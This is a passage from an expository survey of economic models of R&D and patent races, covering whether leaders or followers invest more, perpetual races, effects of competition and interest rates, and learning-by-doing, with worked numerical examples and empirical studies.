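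The pattern of profits also affects how much the firms spend. They work hardest where a small change in the gap makes a large difference to their profits. Such positions are expensive for both firms, and the gap tends to move away from them. Rasmusen's model isolates this effect because the two players share a fixed total benefit, which removes the joint-profit effect. A follower that draws level gains some benefit but must then work harder, while a leader that holds its position keeps its benefit and avoids the extra work. The leader therefore works harder than the follower until the last period, when neither has any future effort to save.

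Endpoints can also save effort, because both firms can stop spending once the gap between them is wide enough to end the contest. This raises the joint payoff near an endpoint and moves the gap towards it. The tug-of-war in Vickers's thesis has such endpoints.

In numerical simulations, Budd and colleagues also found that the firms' efforts and expectations can reinforce each other. The firms choose their efforts based on how they expect the gap between them to change, and those efforts determine how it is likely to change. For example, both firms might expect any lead to be short-lived. Getting ahead is then worth little, so firms that are level spend little. Because being level requires little spending, a follower has a reason to catch up, which makes leads short-lived as expected.

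In some equilibria this feedback makes the follower work harder than the leader, even though all the other effects favour the leader. Profit data alone are therefore of limited use in predicting who will lead, and finding that combined profits rise with the gap would not rule out action-reaction. Increasing dominance can also arise without a joint-profit effect. Athey and Schmutzler (1999) note in *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance* that Luis Cabral derived it from the kinds of research that firms choose.

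### When the same improvement is worth more to the leader

That paper is an early version of their 2001 article, and it asks when leaders invest more in a much wider class of markets, with any number of firms. The firms may differ in costs or product quality but are otherwise alike. If they consider only current profits, three conditions together ensure that a firm that is further ahead invests more:

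- Investment by one firm lowers the return on investment for its rivals.
- The return on a firm's investment rises with its own position and falls as its rivals' positions improve.
- The cost of a further improvement does not rise too quickly as a firm gets better.

Many standard models meet the first two conditions, including Cournot competition with linear demand. They do so because a firm with more customers saves more from a given cut in unit cost, and a firm with a higher margin earns more from each extra customer. Athey and Schmutzler give the example of Wal-Mart, which invested in its own trucks, warehouses and satellite communications as its market share grew.

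This seems to contradict Vickers's result for Cournot competition, but the two results involve different improvements. The same two firms have costs of 0.25 and 0.30. If either could cut its own cost by 0.05 while its rival's stayed the same, the leader would gain 0.019 and the follower 0.016. But a patent on a technology with a cost of 0.20 cuts the leader's cost by 0.05 and the follower's by 0.10. This raises the follower's gain to 0.033, while the leader's is still 0.019. The follower wins the auction because the patent cuts its cost by more.

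In Athey and Schmutzler's published article, one of two countervailing forces is that investment may be less effective for leaders than for followers. This force is strongest when a new technology makes earlier expertise useless, because leaders and followers then need about the same investment to reach a given level. But a follower also has less at stake when the leader is far ahead, and if this effect is large enough, the leader invests more even in a patent race. The follower may still win by luck, and as the new leader it then has the stronger incentive to invest.

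The other force arises when firms are patient and respond to one another's progress. If firms commit to investment plans in advance, looking ahead strengthens the leader's advantage. If they can adjust as they go and more than two are competing, an investment that weakens one rival may encourage a third firm, which reduces the leader's gain from investing. The results for leaders are therefore most reliable when firms are short-sighted or their plans are hard to change.

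Athey and Schmutzler could not show in general that leaders concentrate on small improvements and followers on radical ones. A rival's progress of either kind lowers the return on both kinds of research by the firm itself, so it doesn't necessarily push the firm towards one of them.

Ludkovski and Sircar (2015), in *Technology Ladders and R&D in Dynamic Cournot Markets*, combined Cournot competition with research that succeeds at random times. Each success lowers a firm's cost by one step from its current level, so a follower cannot jump to the front with a single discovery. Leaders tend to invest more in this model, the reverse of Vickers's result for small gaps under Cournot competition. But even a firm whose costs are too high to produce anything may invest, because it could one day have the market to itself.

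## Races that never end

The firms in Vickers's series of auctions know which patent is the last, and they plan backward from it. Most real industries have no last innovation. In a perpetual race, which has no final prize, the leader earns income for as long as its lead lasts, and the follower can always try again. The value of a lead therefore depends on how long the leader expects to keep it, which depends on how hard both firms will work later. Reiko Aoki published an early model of this kind, *R&D Competition for Product Innovation: An Endless Race*, in 1991.

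*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with chances of success that depend on their efforts. The state of the race is the number of innovations by which one firm leads. The firms' combined effort is not always highest when they are level, whereas in Vickers's tug-of-war it is. A leader invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead. A follower invests to regain the lead and to keep the leader from getting that far ahead.

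This is possible because a firm's effort depends on how much its next success would change its prospects. When two active firms are close, a one-step lead may not be worth much because it may last only until the rival's next success. A success can matter more when it widens the gap to the point where the follower would stop trying. The leader then gains a long period of undisturbed income, and the follower loses most of its remaining chance of catching up. Effort can therefore rise as the gap approaches that point and fall once it has passed.

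It is hard to predict whether the firms in a race will keep competing or one will become entrenched. According to Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), who tested such races in the laboratory, small changes in a model's parameters determine which happens.

### Innovating to escape competition

Growth economists have built models of whole economies in which every industry is a perpetual race. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001), Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers assumed that a follower must draw level with the leader before it can overtake. In earlier growth models, the next innovation came from an outsider that replaced the incumbent at once, and tougher competition for customers slowed growth because it reduced the reward for innovating. Under step-by-step innovation, firms that are level earn little from competing with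 each other, so they also innovate to escape the competition. In the 2001 model, this incentive nearly always outweighed the effect of the reduced reward.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion and four co-authors used a simpler version in which the gap never exceeds one step. The leader earns π a year, the follower earns nothing, and two level firms earn (1 − Δ)π each. Δ measures competition and runs from ½, where level firms share the full profit, to 1, where they compete it all away. The follower catches up by copying at a rate h even if it does no research. With effort costing ½x² and no discounting, a level firm's effort x₀ and a follower's effort x₋₁ are

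x₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

x₋₁ = √(h² + x₀² + 2π) − h − x₀

Tougher competition raises x₀, because a level firm has more to gain from getting ahead. It lowers x₋₁, because drawing level brings the follower less. With π = 1 and h = 0.4, the results are:

| Competition (Δ) | Level firm's effort | Follower's effort | Share of time the firms are level | Advances a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 41% | 1.11 |
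| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 26% | 1.11 |

As competition gets tougher, the number of advances first rises and then falls, forming an "inverted U". Fierce competition makes level firms innovate quickly, but it also makes firms seldom level. The rise and fall are slight in this example, and without copying (h = 0), tougher competition always slows innovation.

Aghion and his co-authors looked for the inverted U in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, counting frequently cited patents more heavily. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. As the model predicts, the technological gap between firms was wider in more competitive industries. Since innovation also affects margins, they used policy changes such as privatisations and the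 European single market to isolate the effect of competition.

The pattern did not hold when Aamir Rafique Hashmi (2013) repeated the test with American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship. He suggested that British firms may have been closer to one another technologically than American firms were. That would fit the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports laboratory evidence for the separate effects of competition on level firms and followers.

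Neither the curve nor the British data can show whether leaders tend to stay ahead. The 2005 model assumes action-reaction by limiting a leader to a one-step lead. The leader therefore does no research, and the follower always makes the next advance.

### Protecting the firms that are furthest ahead

In *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit allow a larger gap between leader and follower. They ask how easily the law should let a follower copy the leader, and whether the answer should depend on the size of the lead. Large leads might seem to need less protection, since a firm far ahead has already had its reward and copying would restore competition.

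In Acemoglu and Akcigit's simulations, the best policy gave more protection to leaders that were further ahead. Suppose the law protects leads of five steps or more but lets rivals copy firms with smaller leads. A firm that is two steps ahead then has an extra reason to keep innovating, because it will be protected from copying once its lead reaches five steps. They call this a trickle-down effect, since protecting large leads also raises effort at every smaller lead. Weak protection of small leads also keeps more industries level than full protection for all leaders would, and firms in level industries work hard to escape competition.

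### Why low interest rates can favour the leader

The more patient a firm is, the more it values a distant period of safety. In *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) studied the effect of a fall in r, the interest rate at which both firms discount future profits. Their simplest example is a short tug-of-war in which firms earn profits along the way. When the firms are level, each earns ½ a year. When one is a step ahead, it earns 1 and its rival earns nothing. A two-step lead lasts forever. Effort x costs ½x².

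As in Vickers's tug-of-war, effort equals the gain from one more step. If v(n) is the value of being n steps ahead, then

x(1) = 1/r − v(1)

x(−1) = v(0) − v(−1)

The leader's next success would not raise its income, which is already 1 a year. It would make that income permanent, and a permanent income of 1 is worth 1/r. Liu and colleagues prove that a fall in r raises the leader's effort by more than the follower's, and that the difference grows without limit as r approaches zero. Solving their equations for four interest rates gives:

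| Interest rate | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of the next advance | Share of industry profits that level firms keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 49% | 72% |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.06 | 63% | 54% |
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.96 | 66% | 49% |
| 5% | 7.59 | 3.84 | 66% | 48% |

The last column shows the value of two level firms as a share of the value of all the profits the industry will ever earn. The firms spend the rest competing with each other. A lower interest rate makes permanent leadership more valuable, so level firms fight harder for it and keep a smaller share. The prospect of that fight discourages the follower from catching up, as in Vickers's tug-of-war, and gives the leader an extra reason to move further ahead.

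At an interest rate of 50%, the follower works slightly harder than the leader, so the example shows action-reaction. This result depends on how high the interest rate is relative to the speed of research, so it doesn't require such a high rate. If research cost 25 times as much, an interest rate of 10% would have the same effect, and the average wait for an advance would be about four and a half years.

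The proposition is about amounts of effort and implies less about who wins. When r falls from 10% to 5%, the difference in effort roughly doubles, but the leader's chance of making the next advance hardly changes. As r approaches zero, the yearly profits during the race become negligible relative to the permanent prize, and the example becomes Vickers's tug-of-war, in which a leader one step ahead makes the next advance with probability two-thirds.

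### When the gap can grow without limit

Low interest rates have a stronger effect in the full model, where no lead is permanent. Technology leaks to the follower, which gains a step at a rate κ even without research. In the version that Liu and colleagues solve analytically, each unit of research effort costs the same up to a maximum rate η, which is larger than κ, so a firm generally does research at the maximum rate or not at all.

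As the gap grows, the leader does not give up before the follower. While both work, the gap widens at rate η and narrows at rate η + κ, so it tends to close. Once the follower gives up, the gap still widens at rate η but narrows only at rate κ, so it tends to grow. The same industry can therefore show action-reaction when the firms are close and increasing dominance when they are far apart.

A leader whose rival has given up keeps working for a while to build a buffer against leaks, because slipping back would mean fighting again. The leader stops too once the buffer is large enough.

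When the interest rate falls, both firms keep working at larger gaps than before. But the range of gaps where only the leader works grows faster than the contested range, where both do. A follower at the edge of the contested range now has to compete across a longer range to catch the leader. As r approaches zero, nearly every industry ends up with an inactive follower, and productivity grows only as fast as technology leaks. Growth is therefore highest at a moderate interest rate. The firms' joint value rises with the gap at every gap size, so the result fits the finding of Budd and colleagues that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the joint payoff.

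Taxing the leader's profits or subsidising the follower's research does not change this limit, but faster leakage does if it also applies at very large gaps. Speeding up leakage at those gaps would be close to the opposite of Acemoglu and Akcigit's advice to protect the largest leads most. They wanted to give leaders more reason to pull away, but in this model, leaders already have so much reason to do so at very low interest rates that followers give up.

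### The evidence and the dispute over it

Real interest rates in rich countries fell by about 4.5 percentage points between 1985 and 2015. Market concentration began to rise in the late 1990s, and most studies date the slowdown in productivity growth to between 2000 and 2005. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which the productivity gap between leading and lagging firms widened and leaders became more likely to stay ahead. This order of events fits their model, but it also fits other explanations. Slower diffusion of technology, for instance, would also have widened the gap.

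They fitted the model to the United States, where annual productivity growth fell from 1.10% in 1984–2000 to 0.76% in 2001–2016 and profits rose from 14% to 17% of revenue. The model reproduces these four figures almost exactly, but they chose four parameters to match them, so the close fit does not test the model.

Share prices provide more independent evidence. In an earlier version of the article, Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019) describe a companion study of American companies since 1962. When interest rates were already low, a further fall raised industry leaders' share prices relative to those of followers, and the effect was larger at lower rates. This supports the prediction about the firms' values, but investors could have favoured leaders for reasons unrelated to research.

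Liu and colleagues calculated that after a cut in the interest rate from 4% to 2%, productivity growth would rise for less than one quarter and then drop below its old level. In a comment on the article, Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido (2023) found an error in the time scale and some missing terms in the calculation. They report that, once corrected, the same cut produces a productivity boom lasting about 20 years, and the gap between leaders and followers grows much more slowly. The theorems are unaffected. But Liu and colleagues fit the model to American data by treating 2001–2016 as a period when the economy had already settled at low rates, and on the corrected timing a cut in 2000 would still have been raising growth in 2016.

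The theory also depends on followers catching up gradually. Liu and colleagues accept that lower rates raise investment and growth if one success always puts the follower in front. *Do Low Interest Rates Harm Innovation, Competition, and Productivity Growth?* (López-Salido, Goldberg and Chikis, 2021) estimates a model that allows both small improvements and radical innovations that immediately bring a follower level with the leader. In its estimates, based on firm-level data, followers have a meaningful chance of a radical innovation, so low interest rates increase growth.

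This objection is serious for the claim about growth but weaker for the claim about leaders. Liu and colleagues show that in their three-state example, lower rates still raise the leader's effort more than the follower's, even when the follower can sometimes leapfrog. They conjecture that the growth result would also survive if the chance of leapfrogging vanished as the follower fell further behind. To apply the growth result to a particular industry, we therefore need to know whether a firm far behind can still reach the front with one discovery.

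### Patience with and without a finish line

A higher interest rate can increase the leader's advantage in a race for a single prize but reduce it in a race that never ends. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race with quadratic costs, increasing the discount rate from zero to 10% raises the leader's chance of the next success from 60% to about 65%. In the perpetual example, increasing the rate from 5% to 50% lowers the leader's chance from 66% to 49%.

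The leader in the two-stage race earns nothing until it finishes, so impatience makes it hurry. In a perpetual race, the leader is already earning income, and if it is impatient, it has little reason to spend money now to make that income last longer. An impatient follower still wants the income it would earn by drawing level.

These comparisons assume that both firms discount at the same rate. But greater patience helps a player in the race without luck that Harris and Vickers studied, and in practice leaders can often borrow at lower rates. Liu and colleagues compared the interest that American companies pay on their debt and found that the advantage of the top 5% of firms in each industry over the rest grew as rates fell. Their model leaves out this advantage, and they expect including it would favour leaders even more.

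## Why followers sometimes work harder or take more risk

In a perpetual race, a leader may ease off because it already earns an income. A leader in a race for a single prize can ease off for a similar reason, if its past research still gives it a good chance of making the discovery. This happens in Doraszelski's model, where a firm's hazard rate depends on its current effort x and on its stock of knowledge z:

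h = λx + γz^ψ

Effort x also adds to the stock z, and a fraction δ of the stock decays each year, so z changes at the rate x − δz.

### Resting on past work

With quadratic costs, a firm's best effort is

x = λ(V − Π) + ∂Π/∂z

where V is the prize and Π is the value of the firm's position in the race. The first term is the value of a better chance of winning now, and the second is the value of a little more knowledge. If ψ is 1 or less, so that extra knowledge brings constant or falling returns, the leader has less reason than the follower to work hard. The leader gains less from winning now, because its position in the race is already worth more. Extra knowledge also adds less to that position, because it only brings more chances of a win from which the leader gains less. Doraszelski calls a firm's tendency to cut its effort as its stock grows the pure knowledge effect.

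A simplified case shows the size of the first term. The knowledge stocks are fixed at 0.6 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower, so effort affects only the present chance of success. λ, γ, ψ and the prize all equal 1, the discount rate is 10%, and the loser gets nothing. Without any knowledge, each firm would work at a rate of 0.70, as in Lee and Wilde's race. With these stocks, the leader's position is worth 0.47 and the follower's 0.31, so the leader works at 0.53 and the follower at 0.69. The follower works 30% harder, but the leader's greater knowledge still gives it a higher hazard rate, 1.13 against 0.89, and it makes the discovery 56% of the time.

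Doraszelski's full model, in which the firms' knowledge stocks change over time, has no exact solution, so he solved it numerically. In his main examples, knowledge decays by 20% a year, the loser gets a fifth of the winner's prize, and two firms that start from nothing take three years on average to make the discovery. In one simulation with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock that each firm would hold in the long run, and the follower starts with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout, and the gap closes. The follower has a 14% chance of making the discovery if it comes at the very start, and a 28% chance over the whole race.

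The follower works harder throughout, which is action-reaction by Doraszelski's definition, but still loses 72% of such races. If only past work produces discoveries (λ = 0), the leader is always more likely to succeed, because its stock of past work is always larger, even if the follower narrows the gap.

With ψ = 1, two firms with equal stocks spend less in total than a leader and a follower with the same combined stock. This also differs from the tug-of-war, where total spending is highest when the firms are level.

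### When knowledge makes the leader keener

Increasing returns to knowledge can outweigh the pure knowledge effect early in the race, so that the follower works less than the leader. With ψ = 2, a firm with twice the stock of knowledge gains twice as much from a small addition to it, and a beginner gains almost nothing from its first efforts. In Doraszelski's example, where each firm's long-run stock is 0.54, the follower works harder than the leader once the two stocks add up to about 0.64.

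He repeated the calculation for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. With ψ = 1, the follower always worked harder. With ψ = 2, the follower worked harder at every pair of stocks in only 13% of cases. In 68% of those ψ = 2 cases, the gap always tended to close, partly because the leader loses more knowledge to decay each year. He left out about 4% of the combinations for numerical reasons, including a few that contradicted some of his results.

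The stage races gave the opposite answer because completing a stage brings a firm to a point where its next success is worth more, so progress raises the return on present effort. But in Doraszelski's formula, past work substitutes for present effort, and a firm with a large enough stock of past work would win without doing anything more. He acknowledges that if past work and present effort were multiplied together instead, the leader would have more reason to work.

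The simplified case supports him. If the hazard rate is (1 + z)x and everything else stays the same, the leader works at 0.97 and the follower at 0.90. Whether the follower works harder can therefore depend on whether z is added to x or multiplies its effect. Experiments already under way are closer to the additive case, since they may succeed whatever the firm does next. Better tools or more skilled staff seem closer to the multiplicative case.

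In Doraszelski's model, when a rival's stock of knowledge grows, a firm with little knowledge of its own spends less, while a firm with a lot may spend more. The rival's progress means the race will probably end sooner, so the firm with more knowledge can spend heavily without having to keep it up for long. A larger prize makes this increase in spending more likely.

*Dynamic Investment Strategies and Leadership in Product Innovation* (Dawid, Keoula and colleagues, 2020) models two firms that sell an established product and race to add a new one. Each firm does less research as its rival learns more, because a rival with a large stock of knowledge will soon follow the winner into the new market, which makes winning less valuable.

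The firms' shares of the old market also matter, because of the replacement effect. The firm with more knowledge outspends its rival only if it has a substantially smaller share of the old market. If its share is large enough, it does so little research that the follower is more likely to innovate first, so there is action-reaction in the chance of success as well as in effort. Dawid and colleagues give the example of Apple and Samsung, which introduced tablets in 2010 when they had only 3.4% and 2.8% of the laptop market, compared with Hewlett-Packard's 18%.

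### Why a follower prefers a gamble

A follower can also improve its chances without spending more, by choosing riskier research. Suppose two firms each have time for one more project before a customer buys the better product, and the follower is one point behind. A safe project always adds one point, while a risky project is equally likely to add two points or none, so both add one point on average. If the firms tie, a coin toss decides.

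If both play safe, the follower is certain to lose. If the follower takes the risky project while the leader plays safe, it draws level half the time and so wins 25% of the time. Failure would leave it two points behind instead of one, but it would have lost anyway. The leader never gains from taking the risky project, which would lower its chance of winning from 100% to 75% if the follower plays safe and leave it at 75% if the follower takes the risky project too.

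In a longer race, a firm has something to lose by falling further behind, so its choice depends on the value of each position. In Vickers's tug-of-war, for example, a firm might need a three-step lead to win a prize of 1. Suppose one firm gets a single chance to gamble, moving one step forward or back with equal probability.

| Steps ahead | Value without the gamble | Value with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
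| −2 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| −1 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.761 |

A follower one step behind has only 0.045 to lose and could gain 0.159 by drawing level, so the gamble more than doubles the value of its position. A firm two steps ahead would lose twice as much from a step back as it would gain from a step forward. Level firms would also gamble, because staying level means expensive competition.

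*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) studies an endless race in which firms choose between a safe and a risky technology, and finds conditions under which the leader chooses the safe one and the follower the risky one. *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) lets firms adjust their risk continuously without affecting their average progress. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. In the earlier working paper by Cabral and Anderson, a firm's income rises with its lead but only within limits, so a firm far ahead has little left to gain and a firm far behind has little left to lose.

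The rule has exceptions. Anderson and Cabral also give a condition under which both firms choose risk, and *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* reports that moderate risk is sometimes best.

This kind of risk makes the lead more likely to change hands, but it doesn't make the follower progress faster on average. So if a follower overtakes the leader, that is weak evidence that the follower was working harder.

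### Choosing a different research path

A follower can also improve its chance of catching up by working on something the leader is not. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, uses the example of two laboratories looking for a better superconductor. If both test the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither, and the gap between them stays the same. The follower wants to test a different material because it can catch up only if its material works and the leader's does not. The leader wants to test the same material as the follower to protect its lead, just as the leading boat in a two-boat race copies its rival's course.

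In Cabral's model, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses between two paths, one slightly more promising. Joint profits are the same whatever the gap, which rules out the joint-profit effect. For example, path A might succeed 50% of the time and path B 40%, with each success moving a firm up one step. If the gap widened by a step, the leader would gain 1 and the follower would lose 1. If it narrowed by a step, the leader would lose 2 and the follower would gain 2.

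If the leader takes A and the follower takes B, the gap widens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and narrows with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The leader loses 0.1 on average. If they swap paths, the leader loses 0.4 on average. If both take the same path, neither gains or loses. Each firm has to be unpredictable, because the leader wants to match the follower's choice and the follower wants to avoid the leader's. In equilibrium, the leader takes A, the better path, 80% of the time, and the follower takes it 20% of the time.

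The gap then widens in 20% of periods and narrows in 14%. The follower accepts slower progress on average to be different from the leader. This produces increasing dominance even though the firms spend the same amount and a wider gap would not raise their joint profit.

The result holds only if the two paths are close in quality. In the example, if A succeeded more than about 57% of the time, the follower would take it as well. Cabral's main proof also covers only leads large enough to earn the leader the highest possible income, though he gives two variants for smaller leads. He expects the effect to be stronger if the leader could see the follower's choice before making its own, and weaker if the follower could see the leader's. With more than two firms, a leader cannot copy every rival, and he suspects that the best strategy becomes much more complicated.

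A weaker firm may choose the same research method as its stronger rival. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between an established method and a new one that may turn out to be useless. The stronger firm's advantage lies in the new method, and each firm sees the other's failures. If patents are strong, the weaker firm keeps trying the new method even after the established one offers it a better chance of success. Each failure makes both firms more pessimistic about the new method, so the weaker firm's failures lead the stronger firm to abandon its best method sooner. The weaker firm therefore slows the discovery by duplicating its rival's work.

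### What the industry studies measured

Doraszelski wrote that the available evidence favours action-reaction. For spending, he cites Grabowski and Baxter (1973), who found that chemical firms raised their research budgets when rivals raised theirs, and exploratory work by Richard Caves on 28 American manufacturing industries, in which major firms tended to react the same way. These studies measure effort directly and show that firms respond to each other, but a firm that matches its rival's increase could be ahead or behind.

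Two later studies do identify the followers. Khanna's *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry* (1995) measured firms' positions against a technological frontier for high-end computers. By Doraszelski's account, firms that fell behind the frontier then tried to catch up. But such a frontier measures achievement rather than effort. A firm that moves back towards it may have spent more, learned from the leader's machine or finished a project it began before it fell behind.

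In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive firms trailing the leader innovated more. The result held after controlling for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and firm turnover. It was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. Strategy should matter less in those cases, so this pattern supports the view that the firms were reacting to rivals.

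Product launches can make followers look more active even when neither firm is reacting to the other. Suppose two firms spend the same amount every year and take turns launching a new disk drive, one launch a year, with each drive better than the last. Every launch then comes from the firm that is behind, although both firms work equally hard. Lerner's controls would not remove this pattern, though it would presumably also appear among the firms where he found a weaker effect.

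Lerner's result also fits poorly with Doraszelski's model, which explains why a follower spends more but often still gives the leader the better chance of success. Lerner linked his findings to Reinganum's work on the replacement effect, and Igami's later estimates for the same industry are consistent with this explanation. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites a study by Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004) in which challengers had a stronger incentive to innovate than firms defending a position.

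In drug research, firms also learn from each other. Doraszelski's model leaves out these spillovers, though he cites several studies by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, including one from 1994, on their importance. Spillovers make it harder to infer effort from discoveries, because a follower may succeed more often thanks to the leader's published results. Spending can also be a misleading sign of rivalry, because a firm may do research partly to understand and use what its competitors find.

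*Cash breeds Success* examined who wins patent races, using company accounts and American drug patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. A firm was more likely to win if it held more cash before the race and its rivals held less. This favours leaders if their cash came from earlier success. But cash shows what a firm could have spent, and the study does not establish that the richer firm was ahead in the research.

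### What happens after a close patent race

Winners of patent races are hard to compare with losers because the better firm may win more often. Thompson and Kuhn (2017) addressed this problem in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (working paper; journal version 2020) by using US patent office records to identify races. Applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner then rejects the later firm's overlapping claims, citing the earlier application. Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million examination documents for such pairs and found that 10–11% of patents were in races. The share was 15.7% in computers and 4.9% in biotechnology.

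To estimate the effect of winning, the study used only pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other, where the order might depend on something as minor as a lawyer's illness. The winners and losers looked similar beforehand. Among the 100 companies with the most patents, wins and losses were distributed roughly as if coin tosses had decided them.

Winners were 11% more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and they did 14% more of it. Their later work also stayed closer to the original invention, while the losers seemed to be inventing around the winner's patent. Because who won was nearly random, this is some of the best evidence for increasing dominance within a line of research.

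Thompson and Kuhn's evidence about effort is indirect, because they counted a firm's later patents that cited its patent from the race. A firm that did the same research but patented or cited more would also appear to be doing more follow-on work. One also cannot tell from comparing winners with losers whether winners did more than they otherwise would have or losers did less. The method finds only races in which both firms applied for a patent, so it misses any race in which a follower gave up early, as in epsilon-preemption.

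About two thirds of the losers still got a patent on whatever the winner had not claimed. Thompson and Kuhn regard this as support for models with knowledge accumulation. This finding shows that losing a race need not waste the work, but Doraszelski's result depends on whether past work raises a firm's chance of success enough that the firm eases off before the race is over.

One study found that winning a race had no detectable effect on a company's total research spending. Large firms take part in many races at once and win about half of the close ones, so a single result makes little difference to the budget. Spending on individual projects would therefore be a better test of the responses that race models predict than company accounts are.

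## Learning-by-doing and the growth of a lead

A firm can also build a lead without doing any research, because making a product teaches it how to make the product more cheaply. Economists call this learning-by-doing and describe it with a learning curve, on which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time a firm's total output to date doubles. If Q is that total and the fall is 20%, unit cost is proportional to

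Q^(−0.32)

because 2^(−0.32) = 0.8. Suppose a leader has made 100 units and a follower 50, and the follower's unit cost is 100. The leader's is then 80. If both firms now produce at the same pace, their costs change as follows:

| Units made by leader and follower | Leader's unit cost | Follower's unit cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
| 150 and 100 | 70.2 | 80.0 | 9.8 |
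| 200 and 150 | 64.0 | 70.2 | 6.2 |
| 500 and 450 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 and 950 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the leader is still 50 units ahead in cumulative output, but this gives it almost no cost advantage because the learning curve has flattened. A follower that keeps selling therefore catches up in cost even if it stays 50 units behind.

If the follower sells nothing while the leader goes from 100 units to 500, the gap in unit cost grows from 20 to 52. If the leader sells two units for each one the follower sells, its unit cost stays 20% lower, but the absolute gap shrinks as both costs fall. Whether a lead grows therefore depends on who makes the next sales, and a leader with lower costs can afford to charge less.

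### Competing for one buyer at a time

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan model two firms that sell somewhat different products to an endless line of buyers, who arrive one at a time and want one unit each. The firms set their prices without knowing which product the next buyer prefers. The firm that makes the sale moves a step down its learning curve, which ends after a fixed number of sales.

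Cabral and Riordan apply Vickers's term "increasing dominance" to sales, meaning that the leader is more likely than its rival to make the next sale. They call it "increasing increasing dominance" if the leader's chance of making that sale also grows with the length of its lead. They prove that both properties hold if the firms care very little about the future, or care about it almost as much as the present. Between these extremes either property can fail, and Cabral and Riordan give examples with just two steps of learning in which neither holds.

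The reason is that a sale brings a firm more than its price. Let w be the value to a firm of making the next sale itself rather than letting its rival make it, apart from the money the buyer pays. A firm with unit cost c then sets its price as if its cost were c − w. The leader is the favourite if its adjusted cost is lower, which means that

(c_F − c_L) + (w_L − w_F) > 0

where L stands for the leader and F for the follower. The first bracket is the leader's cost advantage. The second equals the firms' joint future payoff if the leader makes the sale, minus their joint future payoff if the follower does. This is the comparison that decides Vickers's patent auctions, with a cost advantage added. The follower can be the favourite only if its making the sale would raise the joint payoff by more than the cost gap.

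A firm has two motives for making a sale, both included in w. The sale improves its own position and keeps its rival from improving. Later work calls these the advantage-building and advantage-denying incentives.

A version with one step of learning shows how they affect prices. Suppose a firm's first sale lowers its unit cost by 1, and later sales don't lower it further. The extra value each buyer places on one firm's product over the other's is uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. If the firms ignore the future, a leader that has made its first sale wins the next one 67% of the time.

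If the firms value profits from the next sale at 90% of profits today, the leader's chance of making the next sale drops to 55%. The follower gains 0.81 from making a sale, because its costs would then be permanently low, so it charges only 0.10 more than its unit cost. The leader has nothing left to learn, so it gains only by keeping the follower from learning. That is worth just 0.09, because a leader whose rival sells almost at cost earns little more than a firm in an even contest. In this version the leader is always more likely to make the next sale, but its advantage shrinks as the firms give future profits more weight. At 99%, its chance is only 50.5%.

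Before either firm has made a sale, both charge about 0.10 over cost. They compete so hard for the first step that each expects total profits worth 4.2, compared with 5.0 if learning were impossible. Cabral and Riordan prove a similar general result, that the ability to learn benefits society but leaves the firms worse off when the leader's chances grow with its lead.

The leader's advantage is temporary unless the follower gives up. The follower makes some of the sales, so it eventually reaches the bottom of its curve too, and the firms are then equal. In the example with a value of 90%, this takes an average of 2.2 sales. The model can therefore show increasing dominance at every sale and still end in a tie.

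### When the follower may leave

Cabral and Riordan gave an example in which a firm can leave the market and the survivor becomes a monopolist. David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and Yaroslav Kryukov found in 2014 that this can happen under a wide range of assumptions, often alongside equilibria in which both firms survive. In their leading example, unit cost starts at 10 and falls by 25% with each doubling of know-how, until it reaches 3.25. Sweeting, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers*, solved this example again and found the same three equilibria:

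| | Fierce competition | Milder competition | Nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the first unit | −34.78 | 3.27 | 5.05 |
| Chance of lasting monopoly | about 92% | about 15% | 0% |
| Expected price in the long run | 8.26 | 5.74 | 5.24 |

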